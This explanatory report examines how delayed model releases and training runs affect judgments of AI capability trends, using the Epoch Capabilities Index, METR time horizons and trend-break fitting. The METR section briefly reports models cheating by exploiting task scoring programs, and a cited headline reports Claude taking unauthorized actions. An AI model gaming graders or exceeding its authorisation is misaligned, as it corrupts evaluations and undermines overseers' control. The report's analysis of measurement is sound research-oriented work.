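# Judging whether AI progress is on trend when model releases are delayed

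## What a capability trend is and where releases enter it

In early November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to another Associated Press story, carried by WPXI.

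Neither fact settles whether AI progress is on trend. METR's estimate covers one company and a period that ended in October. The postponed training run had not begun, so the delay cannot have changed the scores of models that existed in November and could affect measured progress only through later ones. The current Claude models also stay available, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

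A capability trend is a line that forecasters fit to AI models' test scores, plotted by date. Progress is on trend when scores keep rising at the rate fitted to a stated earlier period, within the error of the fit. Delayed releases make this hard to judge mainly because a model has several dates, which can be more than a year apart.

The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview gave results on benchmarks including SWE-bench (repairing faults in real software), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and that year's US mathematical olympiad. Each benchmark covers a narrow skill and stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Forecasters therefore use broader measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a single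 score per model from many benchmarks, or METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

The frontier is a running maximum, the best score that any model has reached by a given date. If four models appear in order with scores of 100, 104, 102 and 109, the frontier is 100, 104, 104 and 109. It never falls, and it rises only when a new model beats the previous best, so it can stay flat even when many models are released. The public frontier counts only released models.

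Forecasters also track what goes into a model, above all its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Training compute is roughly the number of chips times their speed in use times the running time. Better algorithms get more out of the same operations, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. Compute matters here partly because developers use it before release, sometimes long before, so a very large training run can be evidence of a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

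### From training run to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. At most laboratories, a large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Both stages can raise capability. A company can improve its scores by post-training a model it already has, so a postponed pretraining run does not necessarily mean that progress has halted.

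During training, Anthropic saves copies of the model at different points, called snapshots, and it keeps variants for testing, including one without safeguards. The scores in the system card are for the final snapshot unless Anthropic notes otherwise. Anthropic gave staff a first, early version before that, on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. This was its first such review before wide internal use. The company ran its own evaluations and gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

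Anthropic then released Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partner organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work. The general public eventually received a successor, Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch, Fable 5 is identical to the restricted Claude Mythos 5 except that it does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) and gives degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI.

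*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, distinguishes models that developers use internally before release from those they never release. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before release.

"Internal" and "unreleased" mean slightly different things. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. Under this definition, a laboratory may do much of its internal work with a released model while an unreleased one goes unused. The distinction matters when a company keeps a finished model from the public (a release hold), because if staff still use the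 model to build the next one, the hold may delay only the public release.

### One model, several dates

Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its system card on 7 April, six weeks later. Training presumably ended between those dates, since the February version was an early one, but Anthropic did not give the date in its account of the release decision. Calculating the release lag, the time between the end of a model's training and its public release, requires that date.

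Lags have varied a great deal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models before release, gives two cases from OpenAI. GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its public release, and Voice Engine, a speech system finalised in late 2022, became publicly available in early 2024. These are isolated cases, and the study notes that it could collect only limited evidence because companies publish so little about internal use.

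Some models have a training date but no release date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three from METR's assessment, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026. None had been released when METR published the assessment on 5 November. A fourth unreleased model dated from 2022.

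Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has added a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones. For anyone interested in how fast AI speeds up its own development, the end of that wait may matter more than the day customers get access.

Outside evaluation also has its own date, which can fall before a model's release, as it did for the groups that tested Mythos Preview, or after it, once evaluators have access and have finished their runs. A chart read in the week of a launch may therefore lack the newest model, in which case the most recent part of the trend will look flatter than it should.

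Most public charts, including METR's time-horizon series, place a model at its release date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts code written per employee and also marks models at release, except that it marks Mythos Preview twice, at internal access and at release. The double entry makes sense there because Anthropic's engineers could write code with the model from the first day of internal access.

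Release dates are exact and public for every company. Training dates are mostly secret, and Charnock and colleagues note that developers may not want competitors to know about a new pretraining run well before release. Using release dates does little harm while the release lag stays constant, because every point is then too far to the right by the same amount and the slope of the line is unaffected, but it becomes misleading when the lag changes.

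### Level and rate

Suppose that the best public model scores 112 on some index and that the frontier has been rising by 12 points a year, with a better model every three months. The series can then go three ways. It can continue at the same pace. A one-time delay can push back the next release and all later ones by three months. Or the rate can fall permanently to 8 points a year.

| Months since the change | Old trend | One-time delay of three months | Lasting slowdown |
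|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 3 | 115 | 112 | 114 |
| 6 | 118 | 115 | 116 |
| 9 | 121 | 118 | 118 |
| 12 | 124 | 121 | 120 |
| 24 | 136 | 133 | 128 |

The delay moves the line to the right. After the first missed release, the delayed series stays permanently 3 points below the old trend but climbs just as steeply. The slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate, which lowers the slope, so the shortfall keeps growing, from 1 point after three months to 4 after a year and 8 after two.

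Let *r* be the old rate, *d* the length of the delay and *r′* the lower rate. Once the delay has passed, it leaves a gap of *r* × *d*. The slowdown leaves a gap of (*r* − *r′*) × *t*, where *t* is the time since the change. The two gaps are equal when *t* = *rd* / (*r* − *r′*), which is nine months with these numbers.

The delayed series, which is the harmless case, scores lower than the slowed one until nine months, when both reach 118. After three months it has gained nothing while the slowed series has gained 2 points, so anyone judging by the latest score would mistake the delay for the slowdown. Only the gains between releases distinguish them, at 3 points a quarter for the delayed series and 2 for the slowed one. In real data, it takes several releases to see that difference, because scores are noisy and models are released at irregular intervals.

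Quicker releases can make progress look faster than it is, just as slower ones can hide it. If companies in this example cut their release lag from six months to six weeks, the public frontier would rise by an extra four and a half points even though nobody had trained anything faster. The lag was roughly six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Mythos Preview, but the comparison is loose because Mythos Preview's six weeks ended in a release to partners only.

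The meaning of the delay column depends on whether the company delayed release or training. After a release hold, the column describes only the public frontier, and the best model inside the laboratory may still be on the old trend. If the company stopped training for three months (a training pause), its best internal model may fall behind by the same 3 points.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

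Arguments about whether AI is slowing down often slide between three questions:

- Is the public frontier still rising at its old rate?
- Are the laboratories' best models, released or not, still improving at their old rate?
- Are products arriving when their makers promised them?

Anyone can study the public frontier, since the models are available and evaluators publish their scores. The best models inside the laboratories are much harder to judge. KSL quotes a response to METR's assessment from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that most research happens within the frontier laboratories, so outsiders find it difficult to get a strong sense of the rate of progress. METR had unusual access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most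 informative. The evidence about products consists of what companies promised to release and when they released it, and includes no benchmark results.

The public frontier and the laboratories' best models can show different trends, even for a single company. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's released models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The measured difference is fairly modest. Anthropic had earlier put its acceleration at 1.7 times the old rate, and METR's figure came out at 1.9 because it included new models that were not yet public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Growing release delays could also make the public frontier rise more slowly than the laboratory's best models. In the invented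 example, if the delay between the end of training and release grew by a month with each model, models that finish every three months would come out every four. The public frontier would then rise by 9 points a year instead of 12, while progress in the laboratory stayed the same.

Product dates are even weaker evidence. A company can miss a launch date because of safeguards, price or a shortage of chips, and it has become hard to say what counts as a launch. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as releasing models to select partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, without stopping altogether. Partners may therefore already be using a model that other customers are waiting for.

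An on-time launch also doesn't show that the public has the best model. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected them to release such models publicly. One participant expected companies to train a large base model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. These are a small group's expectations, but if they are right, a company could release every model on schedule while the gap between its best model and its best released model grew.

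## Choosing a measure of capability

To judge whether frontier capability is still rising at its old rate, a forecaster needs one scale that covers both old and new models. The two main candidates are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

### Why a single benchmark runs out

A benchmark can show progress from one model to another only if they get different shares of its tasks right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a benchmark that is too hard for the models being compared and one that is too easy. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

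Models often pass through the useful middle range of a benchmark's scores within months. Scores then level off, and anyone who tracks progress by that benchmark alone will see a slowdown whether or not there is one. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, this is why nobody can connect successive benchmarks into a long trend line.

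Two benchmarks can also give opposite impressions of the same model. Second Thoughts notes that in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often handle a coding task that takes a person 50 minutes but failed almost completely on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which people can often solve in a few minutes.

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues suspected that they were overestimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had yet done well on them. For example, they had estimated that FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was far more difficult than VPCT, a test of visual physics. Models may therefore do well much sooner than expected on a benchmark that looks years out of reach.

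Even on the same problems, a model's score depends on the prompt, how much computing it may use to answer, and the scaffold (the software that gives it its tools). Part of a jump in a benchmark score can come from a better scaffold.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the ECI with the method of Ho and colleagues. The method assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It assumes that

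predicted score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb from near zero to near 100% as capability grows.

Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2 per point:

| Model's capability | Predicted score |
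|---|---|
| 115 | 0.2% |
| 130 | 5% |
| 145 | 50% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 165 | 98% |
| 180 | 99.9% |

Each 15-point step is the same gain in capability, but the step from 130 to 145 adds 45 percentage points to the score, while the step from 165 to 180 adds less than two.

The formula can also be used to calculate a model's capability from its score. A model that scores 88% on this benchmark has a capability of about 155. If the same model scores 27% on a newer benchmark with the same slope, the newer benchmark has a difficulty of about 160. A later model that was tested only on the newer benchmark and scored 62% then has a capability of about 162. Because the first model's results link the two benchmarks, a forecaster can compare the later model with models tested only on the older benchmark.

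In the real calculation, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. The method uses no release dates or training compute figures, so it does not assume the roughly straight rise in frontier capability over time that they found.

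The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper's units, so one of those units equals about 24 ECI points. The paper's value for o3, 2.51, converts to 146.7, which is close to the 147.1 that Epoch AI lists.

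If the frontier advances 15 points a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 14 since September 2024, one point represents about 24 days of progress. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro came out seven weeks earlier and scores 161.7, so the index is not precise enough to rank the two reliably. The interval for GPT-4 spans more than seven months. The anchors have no intervals because their scores are set by definition.

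At this rate, a three-month delay amounts to 3.75 points, which is only slightly more than the distance from Fable 5's score to either end of its interval. A single release is therefore not enough to establish a shortfall of that size.

The scale is also least reliable when benchmarks are close to saturation. On the invented benchmark, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 points, but a rise from 98% to 99% adds 3.5, or almost three months of progress. Some benchmarks contain enough faulty questions to obscure a one-percentage-point difference.

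The largest simplification is to describe each model by a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also make it count roughly twice, even though the models' answers had not changed.

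### How METR measures a time horizon

METR puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing how long people take to do them. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. In March, its suite had about 230 tasks, which would take people from one second to more than 20 hours (METR, 2026).

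A model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model it fits the curve

chance of success = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task. This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve and is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

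With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. These values roughly reproduce METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The same model therefore has a horizon of 12 hours or little more than an hour, depending on the success rate used.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish faster than people do. For tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

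### Where the time-horizon scale gives out

To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. In March it had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the curve in the example above still predicts 37% success at that length. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, three times as much as Fable 5's interval on the ECI.

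Small choices have large effects this close to the upper limit of the task suite. When METR changed its data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including the few it had actually failed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This is because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research engineering tasks. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower it by another 25–40%, although METR was very unsure of that figure.

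Most of these alternatives lower the newest models' 50% horizons and affect older models' horizons less, so they would flatten the most recent part of the trend.

METR also has to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats, for instance by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. It searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to re-score them. Because there are so few long tasks, the measured horizon of a model that cheats on several of them could differ considerably depending on whether METR counts those runs as successes, counts them as failures or leaves them out.

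On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still missing. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every important model.

METR's newest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and apply only to public models. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. For example, METR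 asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Critics had complained for some time that the older tasks were too narrow. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people and that its tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, they involve no other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. METR acknowledges these differences from real work. It once rated its tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16, and the longer ones averaged 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

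A horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can take over a day and a half of somebody's job. It is less clear whether the narrowness of the tasks also distorts the trend, since progress on messy work could be just as fast from a lower starting point. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress on messy work is slower. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. The data cover a few months at one company, but they are direct evidence about real work, which METR's tasks can't provide.

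### Does capability have units?

A deeper objection to both scales is that capability has no natural unit. Anyone can check that two lengths or two durations are equal, but there is no comparable way to check that the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same amount of capability as the step from 150 to 160. The spacing comes from the assumed S-shaped curve, and a curve with a different shape would keep the models in much the same order but widen some gaps and narrow others.

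Whether progress looks steady can depend on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style capability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, and in their fit each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points. A steady gain of 15 points a year would then multiply the horizon by about ten every year. Plotted over time, the same progress would be a straight line in points but an increasingly steep curve in hours.

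The same advance can look much larger on one measure than on another. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Measured in hours, that increase was as large as all the progress up to GPT-5.2. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3, a difference of about six weeks' progress at the usual rate, and their uncertainty intervals overlap.

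Difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

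A forecaster could argue that judging whether progress is on trend only requires comparing it with past progress on the same scale. This works for sudden changes. If the rate of progress in ECI points suddenly halves, the rate just after the change is also half the rate just before it when measured in hours, log hours or any other smooth transformation of the scale. The argument works less well for gradual changes, because the choice of scale can determine whether a trend looks straight or gently curved.

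Even a sudden change can be hard to see on an unsuitable axis. Suppose that progress drops from 15 points a year to 7.5 and stays there. After about seven months the horizon has doubled, so half the percentage growth adds as many hours per month as before the slowdown. Progress would then seem to have recovered on a chart in hours, whereas the logarithm of the horizon would still be rising at half its old slope.

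There is also some evidence that the trend is more reliable than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The check is a blog post, and ErnestScribbler says that AI wrote practically all the code. It also leaves out one error that could change the slope, which would arise if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

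The reply fails if the scale changes over time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models measured on the old one. The new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide. Fithian's result suggests that a scale can also be uneven without anyone changing it. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was about 40, so part of the apparently fast progress between them may have come from crossing the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

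### Which measure for which question

The ECI is the best of these measures for judging whether the public frontier is still on its old trend. It includes many more models than METR's chart, from all the large developers, and its uncertainty intervals at the frontier amount to months, while METR's can exceed a year. Because the ECI averages across abilities, rapid gains in coding could hide a stall elsewhere. If hard new benchmarks arrive late, the best models also get close to full marks on the existing ones, which makes their ECI scores unreliable. New data can change old ECI scores because all the scores are estimated together, so a forecaster should save a dated copy before making a prediction.

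The time horizon suits questions about how much self-contained technical work a model can do, and the 80% figure is more useful than the 50% one to someone relying on the results. A forecaster using the time horizon to check the ECI should plot the horizon's logarithm and give little weight to points near the top of the task suite. The two measures are not fully independent, because both rest mainly on tasks with clear answers. If progress slowed only in work that calls for judgement, the slowdown might not show up in either measure.

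A single benchmark is still the clearest way to judge change in one skill over a short period, for example whether a new model repairs software better than the last one. The same evaluator should have run both models on the same version of the benchmark with the same scaffold, and neither score should be close to 0% or 100%.

Records of real work can show whether AI is becoming more useful at work, but companies choose what to publish. Naam's critique uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. For unreleased models, outsiders depend on developers' own scores, such as Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Infobae, METR warns that this measure may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

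## Fitting the trend and testing it for a bend

Before asking whether progress has left its old trend, a forecaster has to establish what the old trend was. With the ECI as the scale, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose a start date.
2. Decide which models count.
3. Fit a line or a curve.
4. Use it to predict scores that were left out of the fit.
5. Look for a date at which the slope changed.

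The first two steps involve no statistics, but they can change the measured rate by a few points a year.

### Drawing the line

The standard method is least squares. It assumes that score = *a* + *b* × *t*, where *t* is the release date in years and *b* is the rate of progress in points a year, and it chooses *a* and *b* to make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. The slope is

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²,

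where *y* is a model's score and the bars mark averages. Models released far from the average date have the most influence on the slope, so the newest scores matter a great deal, and so does the choice of where to begin.

Most trend studies count only record-setters. Epoch AI fitted its current line to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. (Reasoning models learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer.) The line rises by 14 points a year, and the 13 scores typically miss it by about 1.2 points. Refitting the same table of scores from other start dates gives different rates:

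| First model in the fit | Records | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 16 | 15.8 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 |
| o1, December 2024 | 12 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 | 16.7 |

A forecaster could choose August 2025 as the start to find a slowdown, or December 2024 to deny one. After a year the two baselines would differ by 2.8 points, about the same as the effect of a ten-week delay. The start date therefore needs a justification that doesn't come from the scores. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is a reasonable one, because developers changed how they trained their models at about that time.

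### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes on four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from results on individual questions in several maths benchmarks
- an index built the same way from WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

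The simplest of the eight shapes was a single straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could break once. The other five get steeper with time: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI also tested four ways of choosing the data. The first used only record-setting models, the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the third used the best score available on each day. The fourth drew straight lines between the records and took a value for every day, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

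A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a line, whether or not it captures a real pattern. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window validation, which tests curves on data that was not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the following months. It then added one more model, refitted the curves, predicted again, and repeated this to the end of the data. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also left out single models, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would rank first.

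Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single line from 2023. Across the three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

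WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, which would mean the acceleration is narrower than the other measures imply. It also points out that it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. If that explains the result, WeirdML is only weak evidence against a broader acceleration.

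The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where software can check the answers. That makes such tasks easy to train on with reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

The study has two weaknesses as a guide to slowdowns. Nobody could have drawn the winning pair of lines in June 2024, because no reasoning model was public. The line for reasoning models also describes what happened after the change and would not have predicted it. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, the scores it predicted for the following year were slightly too low.

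The other weakness is that five of the eight curves can only bend upwards. Epoch AI constrained them that way because it was looking for an acceleration. A test for a slowdown should let the quadratic bend in either direction and add a curve that levels off.

### Where the break falls

Epoch AI has published two pairs of rates for the periods before and after the change:

| Analysis | Before | After | How the lines join |
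|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | They meet on 8 April 2024 |
| Data to September 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | They are separate, and the newer starts in September 2024 |

For the older analysis, Epoch AI fitted two lines that meet at a break date. It tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error. The newer analysis sorts models by type and fits a separate line to each type.

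The line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. The line for other models is at about 132.6 on that day. The jump of 4.7 points equals four months of progress at the newer rate. A fit whose two lines must meet can't include a jump, so it probably compensates by making the later line steeper and starting it earlier, five months before any reasoning model came out. Fitting the lines separately prevents the jump from affecting either slope. The "before" rates also differ because the older analysis goes back to December 2021, while the newer one starts with GPT-4 in March 2023.

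The break date is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for it runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate, 13 to 18 for the later rate, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them. The evidence that there was a break is good but not overwhelming. Epoch AI resampled the 17 frontier scores 2,000 times and compared the broken line with a single line, using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The broken line did better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on the other. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, but by 40%, and the break came in October 2024.

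Epoch AI's two analyses give rates that differ by about a tenth with no slowdown involved, so a later drop from 15.5 to 14 points a year would not by itself show that progress had slowed. A fair baseline for 2026 is 14 to 15 points a year.

### The case for a curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

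*h* = *γ* × σ(*δ*₁*t* + *δ*₂).

Here *h* is the horizon in minutes, σ is the logistic function and *γ* is the ceiling. Such a curve rises faster and faster until its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then more and more slowly. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one that had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the 15 horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is biased towards the S-curve. The errors are measured in minutes, but METR fitted its curve to logarithms. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, adds about 260 to the sum of squares, whereas a 50% miss on GPT-4, at about 5 minutes, adds only 7. A curve fitted in minutes therefore has to match the last few models, while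 its errors in the first few years hardly matter. The S-curve also has one more parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had fitted it to.

Later measurements count against the fitted curve. METR's estimates on either side of the inflection date were 91 minutes for o3 and 110 for Grok 4, so the curve should be at about 100 minutes there and have a ceiling of roughly 200. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes. That result alone is weak evidence, because its interval runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. METR measured it on a newer set of tasks, so its horizon is not exactly comparable with the ceiling, but even METR's lowest alternative estimate, 7 hours 11 minutes, is about twice the ceiling.

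Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, which those results don't refute. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of a base ability, from pretraining and ordinary post-training, and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. In their fit, the base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning boost was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

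Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their model, that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection and then levels off. Each new technology takes over as gains from the previous one run out. On this view, the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart comes from a series of separate breakthroughs, and it will continue only if another one as large as reasoning arrives. They say the data are not enough to tell whether one will. They present their model as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have shown a plateau.

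The two-part model gives nearly the same predictions as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so only data from the most recent months can test it. METR's chart is of little use for this because its estimates become unreliable above 16 hours, but the ECI allows a rough check. Under the model, reasoning would be halfway to its ceiling in early June 2026. After that it could at most double the horizon, and the base ability should have little growth left. Ho and colleagues' conversion equates a doubling of the horizon with about 4.5 ECI points. The best public score in early June was 162.5, so if the model is right, the frontier should rise slowly towards 167 and stop.

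Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September, an ECI score of 167. The frontier therefore made in three months all the progress that remained under the two-part model. This is only mild evidence against the two-part model, because the conversion is approximate and a single ECI score can easily be off by 3 points. A confirmed score well above 167 would be much stronger evidence against it.

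### How soon a change of speed shows

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated model capabilities that rise steadily and then faster, while new benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. They generated benchmark scores from this simulation and estimated the capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted a broken line to the frontier without specifying when the break occurred, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one.

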